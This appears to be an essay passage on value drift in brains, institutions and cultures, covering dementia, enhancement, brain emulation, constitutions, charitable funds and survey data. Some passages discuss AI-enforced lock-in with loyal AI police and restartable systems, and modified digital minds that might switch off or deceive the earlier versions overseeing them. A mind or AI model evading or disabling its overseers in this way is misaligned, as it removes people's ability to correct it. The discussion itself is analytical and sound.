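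Patients often notice less of the change than their families do. *Dignity in people with frontotemporal dementia and similar disorders* describes a gradual loss of insight alongside the decline in conduct. But some patients can still state their old values after those values have stopped guiding their behaviour. In 2005 Mario Mendez and colleagues reported sociopathic behaviour in 16 of 28 patients with frontotemporal dementia. When asked about it, these 16 knew that they had done wrong and claimed to be sorry, but they showed no concern about the consequences and didn't act on their remorse.

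This is the clearest clinical case of value drift, since hardly anyone would approve beforehand of becoming callous. It is also the hardest to reverse, because no treatment restores the lost tissue.

### Moderate and radical enhancement

None of these patients set out to change what they cared about. Someone who wants a better memory or a quicker mind would choose the alteration, but might not foresee how it would affect their values.

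The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which would bring people up to or slightly beyond the best that humans can now achieve. He objects to radical enhancement, which would take them far past that. He thinks much of what we value depends on human limits. An ordinary runner can imagine what it is like to win a marathon, because the champion does the same thing much better. If someone could run the distance in a few minutes, the rest of us couldn't imagine what that was like, and our races might seem pointless to her. Her friendships, her work and the books she used to love could come to seem pointless too.

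She would probably be glad of the change, but Agar thinks this gives her no good reason to want it now. He compares such people to the victims in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, who are content once aliens have replaced them. Like Gandhi with his pill, they should decide by the values they have beforehand. An obvious objection is that growing up also makes a child's favourite games seem dull, and few adults would want to undo growing up.

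It is also hard to say where moderate enhancement ends. If the best of each generation exceeded the best of the previous one by only 10 per cent, the best of the twenty-fifth would reach nearly eleven times today's best. Agar's limit holds only if people keep using present-day humans as a fixed standard.

Another philosopher, John Danaher, thinks that people who want to keep their present values have reason to favour enhancement. He starts from the philosopher G. A. Cohen's idea that we have reason to keep valuable things we already have, even if something better could replace them. A man who loves his dog wouldn't swap it for another, even if he knew he would love the new one more. Danaher argues that automation threatens much of what people in Western societies value, and that enhancement could help protect it.

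One of his examples is a surgeon who has spent years mastering her craft when her hospital buys robots that operate more precisely. Drugs that steadied her hands and improved her concentration might let her keep up. He argues similarly about democracy, since citizens can't hold a government to account if it relies on algorithms they don't understand, and about personal achievement, which loses its point if machines do everything for us.

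Danaher admits that, from a conservative point of view, resisting both automation and enhancement might be better, but he doubts that anyone could stop automation. He also concedes that enhancement may come too late, because computers improve so much faster. Most of his examples concern people losing things they value rather than changing their values. A surgeon may value skilled work as much as ever after robots have taken it from her. Agar worries that an enhanced surgeon would stop caring about it. Both could be right, because a drug that steadies a surgeon's hands changes her far less than an enhancement that makes human surgery seem trivial to her.

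### Parts that fit together

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, warned in 2009 that even a promising improvement to the brain might upset a person's motives. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so strengthening one part may cause its signals to overwhelm the rest.

Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, in which people lack a small piece of chromosome 7. They are unusually sociable, and as children they often show little fear of strangers, but they have great difficulty with tasks such as arithmetic and drawing shapes. Following the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, he suggests that the front of the brain stays near its usual size while the back is smaller, so frontal signals, including some social emotions, dominate. A larger frontal cortex in an otherwise normal brain might have a similar effect.

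Yudkowsky also expects the risk to grow with each change. A first change may work well, but it takes the brain outside the conditions in which it evolved, so a second or third is more likely to break something. If the person's goals shifted only slightly each time, she might not notice.

The syndrome is well documented, but the lesson Yudkowsky draws from it is conjecture. The missing piece of chromosome contains more than two dozen genes, and any of several could affect sociability directly. People with the syndrome also lack these genes from conception, so their case doesn't show what would happen if an adult altered a brain that had developed normally. Many people recover lost abilities after a stroke because other brain regions take over, and a brain might also adjust to small improvements if they came slowly enough.

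Evolution gives a more general reason for caution. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, describes Algernon's law, which holds that if evolution could easily have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change probably doesn't help people have more descendants. There are exceptions. For example, we have more food than our ancestors did, so a brain that burned more energy would be little disadvantage today. But evolution selected for reproduction, not for honesty or compassion, so a change that helped people have more descendants could still make them less kind.

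### Would smarter people keep their values better?

The essay *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more hopeful. It argues that people can observe their own minds, and that those who understand how motivation works can notice when they are drifting and do something about it. Greater intelligence would improve this self-understanding, in which case a smarter person would have more stable values. The essay proposes brain implants that regularly translate their calculations back into ordinary brain activity so that the user could keep track of them, but it leaves open what algorithm they should use. It also grants that some worrying changes, such as caring less about outsiders, wouldn't cripple a person as an addiction might. It considers these changes harder to counter, though it argues that the same kind of self-understanding would help.

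Nobody has raised people's intelligence and tracked their values afterward, but the evidence on introspection suggests that people might not notice if their values changed. In an experiment that Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2012, people filled in a survey about moral questions, and a trick with the paper reversed the meaning of some of their answers. Most failed to notice at least one reversal, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had said. Frontotemporal dementia can take away both a value and the insight needed to notice its loss. If an enhancement altered both, the person might find the change in their values just as hard to detect.

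Benson-Tilsen supports intelligence amplification, mainly because he thinks people today aren't clever enough to make advanced AI safe. He wants to create many people whose ability is seven standard deviations above average. On a normal curve, that is about one person in a trillion. About 117 billion people have ever lived, so there has probably never been such a person whose values we could examine. He wouldn't go beyond that level, because he sees many risks in changing the process that creates human beings.

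In his view, the risk of value drift depends on the method. He favours editing or selecting an embryo's genes. The child would grow up in the ordinary way and have no earlier values to lose, though she might still end up with values her parents would reject. Most of his other methods also start with a human brain and modify it.

In a later essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), he argues that values depend partly on understanding, so smarter people might also arrive at better ones. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he lists reasons for doubt, not all of which he accepts. A method that raises IQ might also change people's interests or values directly, or make them more capable without making them wiser. He compares this to a three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. A reader of his overview adds that nobody knows how to make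 a human or artificial mind much more intelligent while keeping its preferences the same.

### Replacing neurons and copying brains

The most extreme alteration would be to replace the whole brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that simulates a small part of a patient's brain on a computer, connects the simulation in its place, and lets the patient press a button to switch between the simulation and the original tissue. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves to the next part. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so replacing a million a second would take about a day.

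If every artificial neuron did exactly what the original did, the patient would respond to everything as before, and his values would presumably survive. But small errors could add up. Suppose each artificial neuron passes on a signal 1 per cent too strongly. One such neuron makes no noticeable difference, but a signal that passes through fifty in a row comes out about 64 per cent too strong. If the errors were random, with some signals too strong and others too weak, the typical error would be only about 7 per cent. Feedback in real brains might also correct some of the error. The button wouldn't be a reliable test, because at each press the patient compares himself only with how he was a moment ago, and he uses a partly replaced brain to do it.

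In whole-brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain in great detail and simulate it on a computer. An exact copy should start with the same values, if values depend only on what the scan records. Benson-Tilsen thinks this method carries the greatest risk of value drift of all those he covers, because the first copies probably wouldn't be exact. Scientists know little about the processes in neurons that take more than about five seconds. The structures beneath the cortex, which he considers especially important for values, are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model. Engineers would have to fill these gaps with whatever made the simulation work, and it could work well without having the same values as the original.

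This remains conjecture. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how each cell behaves.

If an exact copy did exist, changing it would be far easier than changing a living brain. An engineer could alter it, test a thousand versions overnight and keep the one that solved problems fastest, whatever else had changed. The mix of values among copies could also shift without any editing. Suppose a company runs one copy each of a thousand people, a hundred of whom don't mind working without rest. If it doubles the number of copies of those hundred every month and leaves the others alone, their share grows from 10 to 78 per cent in five months, even though no copy's values have changed.

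Software offers one protection that a living brain lacks, because the original can stay in storage. A reader of *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests that a copied mind should leave an earlier version of itself running, able to examine each modified version and undo its changes. The reader adds that this would work better if the modified versions stayed honest about what they had become. It also requires that they can't switch off the earlier version. They might want to, for the same reason that Gandhi at 60% of his original pacifism would ignore a plan he made at 100%.

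## Do institutions keep the purposes they were founded on?

An institution can outlive its founders, so founders who want it to keep its purpose must rely on people they will never meet. These founders usually write the purpose into a charter or constitution, which gives later members a fixed standard to check themselves against. But members can change what the institution does while its name, its rules and most of its staff stay the same.

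Britain's House of Lords grew out of consultations between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century. In 1900 it was a chamber of mostly hereditary aristocrats, and the new Labour Party wanted to abolish it. Instead, governments of different parties limited its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958, and removed most of the hereditary members around 2000. By the early 2000s, the chamber had become a significant defender of civil liberties, according to Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, though no single reform gave it that role.

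### Four kinds of gradual change

Mahoney and Thelen use a scheme that Thelen had developed with the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck in 2005. It distinguishes displacement, layering, drift and conversion.

In displacement, new rules replace old ones. This happens suddenly in a revolution, but it can also take decades. China's leaders, for example, allowed markets to grow alongside the planned economy, and the state-run system lost ground as more people moved to the markets.

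Layering means adding new rules while leaving the old ones in place. Social democrats across Europe have stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions, but not from adding voluntary pensions alongside them. Conservatives hope the balance will eventually shift towards the voluntary schemes. If better-off workers come to depend on those, they may stop voting for generous public pensions, which could then shrink into a safety net for the poor without anyone repealing them.

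In this scheme, drift means that rules stay the same while changing circumstances alter their effect. After the Second World War, millions of Japanese moved to the cities, but the ruling Liberal Democrats, who were strong in the countryside, neglected to redraw the electoral districts to match. By the general election of 1972, a vote in the most favoured district counted for almost five times as much as one in the least favoured. Drift of this kind differs from value drift, because politicians may let a rule drift on purpose without changing their own values.

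In conversion, people put existing rules to new uses. The Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) began with a mainly religious mission. As society became more secular, new leaders gradually turned it into a community organisation with broader aims.

Mahoney and Thelen expect the kind of institutional change to depend on whether defenders of the old arrangement can block reforms and on how freely people can interpret and enforce the rules.

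| | Little freedom to interpret | Much freedom to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block reforms | layering | drift |
| Defenders can't block reforms | displacement | conversion |

Defenders of an institution who can block its repeal often can't stop others from adding new rules to it. A veto doesn't help them against drift either, because stopping drift requires updating the rules. Conversion is easiest where the rules are loosely worded. For example, if a law limits unemployment benefit to people who are "actively seeking work", officials can make the benefit generous or harsh by deciding what counts as seeking.

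Looser enforcement can also strengthen an institution. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 set up a commission against workplace discrimination, which Congress kept weak as part of a compromise. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law so broadly that the United States developed one of the strongest systems of affirmative action in the world. Legislators could call this a success or a betrayal of the commission's purpose, depending on whether they had wanted to end discrimination or to keep the commission weak. Many institutions begin as similar compromises, so they may never have had a single purpose to keep.

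The meaning of a purpose can also change without anyone planning it. *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles* (Bate and Lloyd, 2026) describes how a small business that answers its customers with AI may come to think of good service as a quick reply rather than a careful one, while its written values stay the same. The paper gives plausible examples but no measurements, so it is unclear how common this is.

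### The polio foundation

Franklin Roosevelt, who could not walk unaided after having polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. Its volunteers collected small donations in a yearly campaign called the March of Dimes, which paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine. The United States had nearly 58,000 cases of polio in 1952, the worst year. Salk's vaccine proved effective in 1955, and by 1962 there were fewer than 1,000 cases a year.

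The foundation now had offices, experienced staff and thousands of volunteers, but its main task was nearly done. The sociologist David Sills studied those volunteers for a 1957 book, published before the foundation had announced its next step. According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, the foundation had to ask what becomes of volunteers' energy and devotion once they have finished the job. Sills called it "succession of goals" when an organisation achieves its goal and adopts another.

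In 1958 the foundation, now called March of Dimes, expanded its work to birth defects, arthritis and viral diseases. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* describes how it lost donations, volunteers and public support because of this broader mission, and how it recovered after narrowing its work to birth defects. It later took on premature birth as well, and now describes its aim as the health of all mothers and babies.

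Whether the foundation's values changed depends on what its supporters originally cared about. If they cared about protecting children from disease, and polio was the disease they knew how to fight, the foundation changed only its target. If they cared about polio in particular, perhaps because it had struck someone in their family, the foundation replaced their purpose with another. The loss of volunteers suggests that many did care about polio in particular, although some may have found the new mission too vague. Polio still mattered to the people it had paralysed, who needed braces and care long after new cases had become rare.

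A less flattering explanation is that the foundation's leaders had come to value the organisation for its own sake. They could have closed it and given the remaining money to others. They may have kept it going because it was good at helping children, in which case it was still a means to them, but if they looked for a new cause so that it could survive, they had started to treat it as an end. These motives are hard to tell apart from outside. Knowing whether the leaders chose birth defects because the need was great or because the cause would attract donors would help, though they may well have had both reasons.

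The foundation did well by a moving standard, which compares each goal with the one before it. Birth defects and polio both disable children, and many babies with birth defects are also premature, so each new goal was close to the last. It is harder to judge the foundation by a fixed standard, which compares every goal with the original one, since Roosevelt caught polio at 39 and today's foundation would have had little to offer him.

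### How long constitutions last

Constitutions are the best-studied written protection for an institution's purposes. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that only half last more than nineteen years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, because he calculated that a new generation would be the majority by then.

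The risk changes with age. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), written by one of the book's authors, puts the yearly chance of replacement at about 27 in 1,000 at its peak, when a constitution is fifteen years old, and about 20 in 1,000 at fifty. These rates seem too low to fit a median lifespan of nineteen years, which requires an average risk of about 36 in 1,000. If the risk never rose above 27 in 1,000, half of all constitutions would last at least 25 years. The lower rates may come from a statistical model that smooths out or adjusts the raw record.

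*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) found that wars and other crises endanger constitutions, and it describes ambitious leaders as a principal threat. Constitutions last longer if they are fairly easy to amend, if many groups have a stake in them, and if they are detailed. Ease of amendment helps because people who can amend a constitution have less reason to replace it. A founder who forbids all change in order to protect a constitution may therefore shorten its life.

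These studies measure how long a constitution's text stays in force, which is a poor guide to whether its values last. Japan has not amended its constitution since it took effect in 1947, and Article 9 still renounces war. In 2014, however, the cabinet reinterpreted Article 9 to let Japanese forces help defend an ally under attack. A count of surviving constitutions would miss this kind of change, known as conversion. Denmark, by contrast, adopted a new constitution in 1953 but remained a parliamentary democracy with a monarch.

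### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions put certain principles beyond amendment. Germany's, written in 1949 after the Nazis had used legal means to dismantle democracy, bars any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity or the country's democratic and federal order. Under the American constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

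Such clauses can protect bad values as well as good ones. In March 1861, Congress tried to prevent civil war by approving a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and four years later the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery.

A clause that protects a principle but not itself has a weakness, because legislators can repeal the clause and then change the principle without breaking any rules. A clause can also forbid its own repeal, but that raises the question of whether a rule can govern itself.

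The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross examined a version of this puzzle in 1969. In Denmark, a change to the constitution once needed the votes of 45 per cent of the whole electorate in a referendum. A proposal in 1939 narrowly failed with 44.5 per cent. The constitution of 1953 passed with 45.8 per cent, and one of the things it did was to lower the threshold to 40 per cent. The old rule had authorised its own replacement. Put as an argument, this looks impossible:

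1. The constitution can be changed only with 45 per cent.
2. With more than 45 per cent, voters have adopted a rule that requires only 40.
3. Therefore the constitution can be changed with only 40 per cent.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, yet it is supposed to follow from it. Ross inferred that the amendment rule couldn't be the source of the change, and that there had to be a more basic norm that no legal procedure could amend. Roughly, the norm is that people should obey the authority set up by the present rule until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on.

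A common reply is that a rule can be used to amend itself without contradiction, because the old version applies until the change and the new one applies after it. The philosopher Peter Suber gave a different answer in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). He pointed out that legal systems often amend their amendment rules, whether or not doing so is logically consistent. In his view, such a change is valid because officials and citizens accept it. If he is right, even an unamendable clause binds people only as long as they treat it as binding.

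Self-amendment also allows a slide like Gandhi's. If Danish voters kept lowering the threshold by 5 points at a time, it would reach zero after eight more revisions, and each would need fewer votes than the last.

### The yearly chance of losing a purpose

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia on condition that the cities invest the money for 200 years. During that time, the funds were supposed to lend money to young craftsmen starting a business. Demand for such loans dwindled in the nineteenth century, but the funds survived. Founders Pledge's *Investing to Give* reports that in 1990 Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million, which went to charitable causes.

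Philanthropists who are thinking of saving for the distant future want to know how likely a fund is to abandon their values, because if it probably will, they have a reason to give now. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* puts the chance for institutions at about 0.5 per cent a year, based on two sources. One is a tentative figure from the economist Philip Trammell, which covers both value drift and the seizure of assets. He based it on what he called a cursory look at foundations and other institutions from the past thousand years that were meant to last and had fairly well-defined values. The other is an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that nations have a 0.5 per cent chance of ceasing to exist in any given year.

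Asset seizures probably account for little of this. Of 23 major countries, only Russia and China expropriated assets nationwide between 1900 and 2018, a rate of 0.05 per cent a year when countries are weighted by market size.

If the yearly chance of loss stays the same, losses add up just as copying errors do, with each year counting as one copy.

| Yearly chance of loss | Half are left after | Left after 100 years | Left after 500 years |
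|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 138 years | 61% | 8% |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | 0.004% |

The choice between these rates matters a great deal to anyone planning centuries ahead, and there is little evidence for the lowest one. Some effective altruists think charities and religious groups have lost their purposes at more than 2 per cent a year.

A quick look at history also tends to make the rate at which institutions lose their purposes seem too low, because failures are easier to forget. Suppose 1,000 foundations started 200 years ago and lost their purposes at a rate of 2 per cent a year. About 18 would still have them. A researcher who knew of all 18, but of only 30 that failed, would conclude that 18 out of 48 had survived, which implies a rate of about 0.5 per cent a year.

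An institution can survive without keeping its purpose. A reader of *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* objected that many old institutions have survived by changing their values. The Catholic Church promotes quite different things from those it promoted in the eleventh century. We can therefore learn little about purposes from Sandberg's figure for nations. Using a yearly chance of losing a purpose also treats the loss as a single event, but it would be hard to name the year in which the YMCA stopped being mainly religious.

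Founders Pledge, which advises donors, thinks a well-designed fund can avoid most of the danger, for example by being legally required to give its money to charity. That would stop trustees from keeping the money, but not from giving it to charities the founder would have disliked. When Founders Pledge planned such a fund, it considered a legally fixed objective of doing the most good for all sentient beings, whenever and wherever they live. It kept the wording broad so that the fund could take account of new moral insights. But broad wording also gives trustees plenty of freedom to interpret the objective, which makes what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion easier. Franklin's instructions left less room for interpretation, and they went out of date.

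Splitting the money among several foundations makes it more likely that at least some of it will stay with the original purpose. If five foundations each have a 13 per cent chance of keeping their purpose for a century, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one will do so is about 50 per cent. The average share of the money that stays with the original purpose is still only 13 per cent. The foundations' fates may not be independent, though, if their trustees all read the same books and go to the same universities.

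### Institutions that might never change

An institution might also keep its purpose too well. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can in practice change the values that govern a society. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the relevant work at least as well as people, would make extreme forms of lock-in technically possible. They claim that institutions built on AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

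Such an institution would first have to preserve a detailed record of its values. Computers can do this by keeping many copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of getting a given symbol wrong, and the institution compares and repairs its copies every year. With 21 independent copies, it could store a billion symbols for a million years with about a 3 per cent chance of losing even one.

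But the Lords, the YMCA and Japan's constitution changed because people interpreted and applied old rules in new circumstances, not because someone lost the text. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could also store whole minds, such as digital copies of its founders' brains. In a hard case, it could start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. AI systems would then carry out the rulings. Unlike officials, they wouldn't age or retire, and their operators could restart them from a stored version before their goals shifted.

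The institution would also have to survive what has made institutions unstable in the past, which Finnveden and colleagues say includes foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. Digital minds needn't die, and loyal AI soldiers and police wouldn't join a rebellion. If most of the world's economic and military powers backed the institution, no foreign rival could overthrow it, and it could suppress technologies that threatened it. Copies stored far apart would protect it against natural disasters.

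All of this assumes that engineers can build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, and that one institution, or a firm alliance, gains control and keeps it. Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue that lock-in would be feasible, not that it will happen, and even its feasibility is disputed. Holden Karnofsky, who has made a similar case, admits in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his own discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson has argued that large organisations and old software both tend to decay as they grow more complicated, which suggests that a government that ran on AI would too.

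An institution that refuses to adapt may also lose ground to rivals that will do whatever works, so lock-in probably requires that there be no serious rivals. The storage calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a hacker or a faulty update could corrupt all 21 at once.

Stored copies of the founders might not help much either. A copy of someone from this century would understand very little of a dispute a million years from now. The institution would have to teach the copy a great deal before the copy could rule sensibly, and what it learned might change its values. If the institution kept the lessons short to prevent that, whoever prepared them could largely determine the ruling.

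## How fast do the values of a culture change?

Few cultures have a founding document to check their values against, so researchers compare survey answers from different decades or look for traces of old values in how people behave centuries later. The surveys show some values changing a great deal within a lifetime, while the historical studies find that some differences between places have lasted 500 years or more. Both findings can be right, because a whole country can change while still differing from its neighbours in the same ways.

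### New people or changed minds

Suppose that every year 2 per cent of a country's adults die or emigrate, and an equal number of young people and immigrants take their place. If 70 per cent of the newcomers hold some view, but only 30 per cent of the leavers do, support rises by

0.02 × (70 − 30) = 0.8 points

a year, though nobody changes their mind. This is cohort replacement. At that rate it takes fifty years to replace everyone. A country that started with 30 per cent support would by then have reached 70 per cent, and would stop there unless later newcomers were keener still.

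If some of the people who stay also change their minds, the yearly change in support is

r(n − l) + (1 − r)c

where r is the share of people replaced, n and l are the levels of support among newcomers and leavers, and c is the average change among those who stay. Like the Price equation, this separates a change in who is present from a change in the people themselves. If support in the example rose by 1.3 points a year, replacement would account for 0.8 points and changed minds for the other 0.5.

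Replacement also can't change opinion faster than the population turns over. With 2 per cent turnover a year, it can move opinion by at most 2 percentage points a year, and only if every newcomer holds the view and no leaver does. Any faster change means that some people have changed their minds.

Most surveys question a new sample each time, so researchers follow groups of people born in the same years rather than individuals. If Americans born in the 1940s gave the same answers in 1980 and 2010, but people born later answered differently, most of the change came from younger generations replacing older ones. In 2016 David Voas and Mark Chaves found this pattern for religion in the General Social Survey. Each generation of Americans was less religious than the one before. Of those born before 1935, 94 per cent had a religious affiliation, compared with 71 per cent of those born after 1975.

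By contrast, attitudes to same-sex marriage shifted mainly because individuals changed their minds. In the same survey, support rose from about 12 per cent in 1988 to 35 per cent in 2006. Dawn Baunach calculated that roughly two thirds of the shift came from such changes and a third from younger generations replacing older ones. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's panel data, in which gay rights was one of the few subjects on which many people had lastingly changed their views.

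The two processes can also cancel each other out. Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that the Christian share of American adults had stayed between 60 and 64 per cent for five years, although 80 per cent of the oldest adults called themselves Christian and only 46 per cent of the youngest did. With 1.5 per cent of the adult population replaced each year, that gap alone should lower the share by about half a point a year. Either some of the people who remained in the population had become Christian, or the decline was too small for the surveys to detect. If the gap remains, the share will probably start to fall again.

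### Forty years of the World Values Survey

The best evidence on the speed and direction of change across many countries is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has had seven rounds. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries. Some of these countries changed a lot in a few decades, and not always in the same direction.

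| | Earlier survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Australia: obedience is an important quality in children | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistan: the same | 32% | 49% |
| Australia: divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Pakistan: the same | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Canada: homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Hong Kong: the same | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Canada: responsibility is an important quality in children | 53% | 47% |
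| Hong Kong: the same | 19% | 52% |

The last change took place between 2000 and 2021, at about 1.6 points a year. At 2 per cent turnover a year, Hong Kong would have replaced 42 per cent of its adults in that time. For replacement to explain the whole rise, support would have to be 79 points higher among the newcomers than among the leavers. It is far more likely that many people changed their minds or began to understand the question differently.

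To find out whether countries were growing apart, Jackson and Medvedev put the answers to the 40 values questions that appeared in every round on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the standard deviation of the countries' averages. This spread grew for 27 of the questions. It grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children. Across all 40 questions the trend was much weaker, with the spread growing by about 0.004 per round, or 0.02 from the first round to the last.

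More countries joined the survey over time, which could make the world look more varied even if no country had changed. Jackson and Medvedev therefore repeated the analysis with 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not clearly widen after that. The divergence also slowed in the full sample.

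Most of the divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest. On the seven questions with the largest divergence, people in Europe, Oceania and the Americas became steadily more tolerant of individual choice, while average answers in Asia and Africa hardly changed. Wealth alone doesn't explain this. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but the gap between their views of homosexuality widened by half. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries became more alike. The association between geographic closeness and similarity of values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last, although the first figure comes from only 11 countries and is very uncertain.

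Earlier research on the same survey, which Jackson and Medvedev review, had found a worldwide shift towards individualism. That is consistent with the divergence they found, because countries can move in the same direction at different speeds. The divergence could also be temporary, if some countries started changing later than others. Suppose support for divorce rises from 20 to 80 per cent in two countries, by one percentage point a year, but the second country starts thirty years after the first. The gap between them grows for thirty years, stays at 30 points for another thirty, and then closes. The recent slowdown would fit this explanation, but Pakistan's growing regard for obedience doesn't, because Pakistan was moving away from Australia rather than following it.

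### Pogroms six centuries apart

Some differences between places have lasted much longer than any survey has run. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many townspeople accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and in some towns they murdered Jewish residents. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth studied 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and in the 1920s, and tested whether the 235 towns with a pogrom in 1348–50 were more hostile to Jews than the others nearly 600 years later.

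| | Pogrom in 1348–50 | No pogrom in 1348–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| Nazi vote in 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Jews deported, per 100 living there in 1933 | 35.6 | 24.2 |
| Letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*, per 10,000 people | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Synagogues attacked in 1938 | 93.8% | 79.1% |

The first row, which looks the most dramatic, depends on very few cases. Pogroms occurred in the 1920s in 19 of the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom and in one of the other 88. With one more pogrom in the smaller group, the ratio between the two rates would have fallen from about seven to less than four. Still, scattering the twenty pogroms among the towns at random would produce a split this lopsided only about once in 85 times, and all the other measures show a difference in the same direction. The gap also remained when Voigtländer and Voth compared each town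 with its two nearest counterparts, typically about 20 miles away.

Jews had largely disappeared from Germany by about 1550 and returned in larger numbers only in the seventeenth century, so hostility toward Jews must have survived in many towns where none lived. Church carvings and passion plays may have kept it alive. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 massacre every year until 1968. Most of the towns were small and few outsiders moved in, so children learned mainly from people whose families had long lived there. The link between medieval and later hostility was weaker in towns with a strong tradition of long-distance trade and in those that grew fast after 1750.

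Across towns, the correlation between medieval and 1920s pogroms was 0.17. If hostility faded at a constant rate over 23 generations, about 93 per cent of the difference in hostility between towns must have carried over from each generation to the next. The true figure would be higher, since whether a pogrom happened is only a rough sign of how hostile a town was.

Towns roughly kept their rank order in hostility, while the general level of hostility rose and fell. By 1914 Germany's anti-Semitic parties had shrunk almost to nothing, yet within twenty years the Nazis were in power. Even among the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom, 213 had none in the 1920s.

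### The plough and women's work

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested an idea of the economist Ester Boserup. Farming with a plough takes more upper-body strength than farming with a hoe, and is harder to combine with looking after small children. Boserup argued that in societies with ploughs, men therefore worked the fields while women worked at home, that people came to see this as natural, and that the belief persisted after they stopped farming.

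To test this, Alesina and colleagues matched 7,612 present-day language groups to records of how their ancestors farmed. They combined these matches with a detailed population map to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors used the plough. They compared 165 countries, adjusting for income, climate, early political organisation and other differences. Where everyone had such ancestors, the share of women who were in the labour force was 12.4 percentage points lower than where nobody did, with a standard error of 3 points. The average share was 51 per cent. Women also owned fewer firms, and their share of seats in parliament was about 5 points lower, although the gap in parliament appeared only after adjusting for income.

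Societies that already kept women at home might have adopted the plough more readily. Alesina and colleagues addressed this by comparing places according to whether their soil and climate suited crops that benefit more from ploughing, such as wheat and barley, or less, such as sorghum and millet. The results were similar. The pattern also appeared among immigrants' children who had grown up in the same country under the same laws, so at least part of it seems to come from what families pass on.

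Women's employment still rose in countries with a long history of ploughing. The theory also can't explain differences within Western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors used the plough.

### When traditions last

If some traditions last and others don't, a natural explanation is that old ways are worth keeping only while conditions stay the same. Nunn, in *History as evolution*, presents a simple model of this. In each generation, people choose between two actions, one of which suits current conditions. The right choice is worth β and the wrong one costs β. Some people pay a cost κ to find out which is right, and the others copy a random member of the previous generation. In every generation there is a chance Δ of a shock, after which either action is equally likely to be the right one. The share of people who follow tradition settles at

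(κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

or at zero if Δβ is larger than κ. Take β as 10 and κ as 4. If the chance of a shock is 10 per cent, about 83 per cent of people follow tradition. If it is 20 per cent, about 63 per cent do, and at 40 per cent nobody does. In this model tradition leaves people no better off in the long run. It spreads until copying pays no more than thinking for oneself, so everyone ends up with an average of 6.

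Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, looked for the same pattern in real populations. They measured how much temperatures varied between 20-year generations from 500 to 1900 and compared this with answers about tradition in the World Values Survey (UCLA Anderson Review). People whose ancestors lived in less stable climates cared less about tradition. Nunn adds that other customs also lasted better among groups with a stable past, including descendants of immigrants to the United States and Indigenous peoples of the United States and Canada.

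This result now looks less secure. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared Giuliano and Nunn's description of their analysis with their computer code and found several major inconsistencies. A published correction fixed some of them. After changing the code to match the text, Bertoli and colleagues found what they call a "more nuanced" relationship between climate and tradition. The model's logic doesn't depend on this test, but the evidence that it applies to whole peoples is weaker than it seemed.

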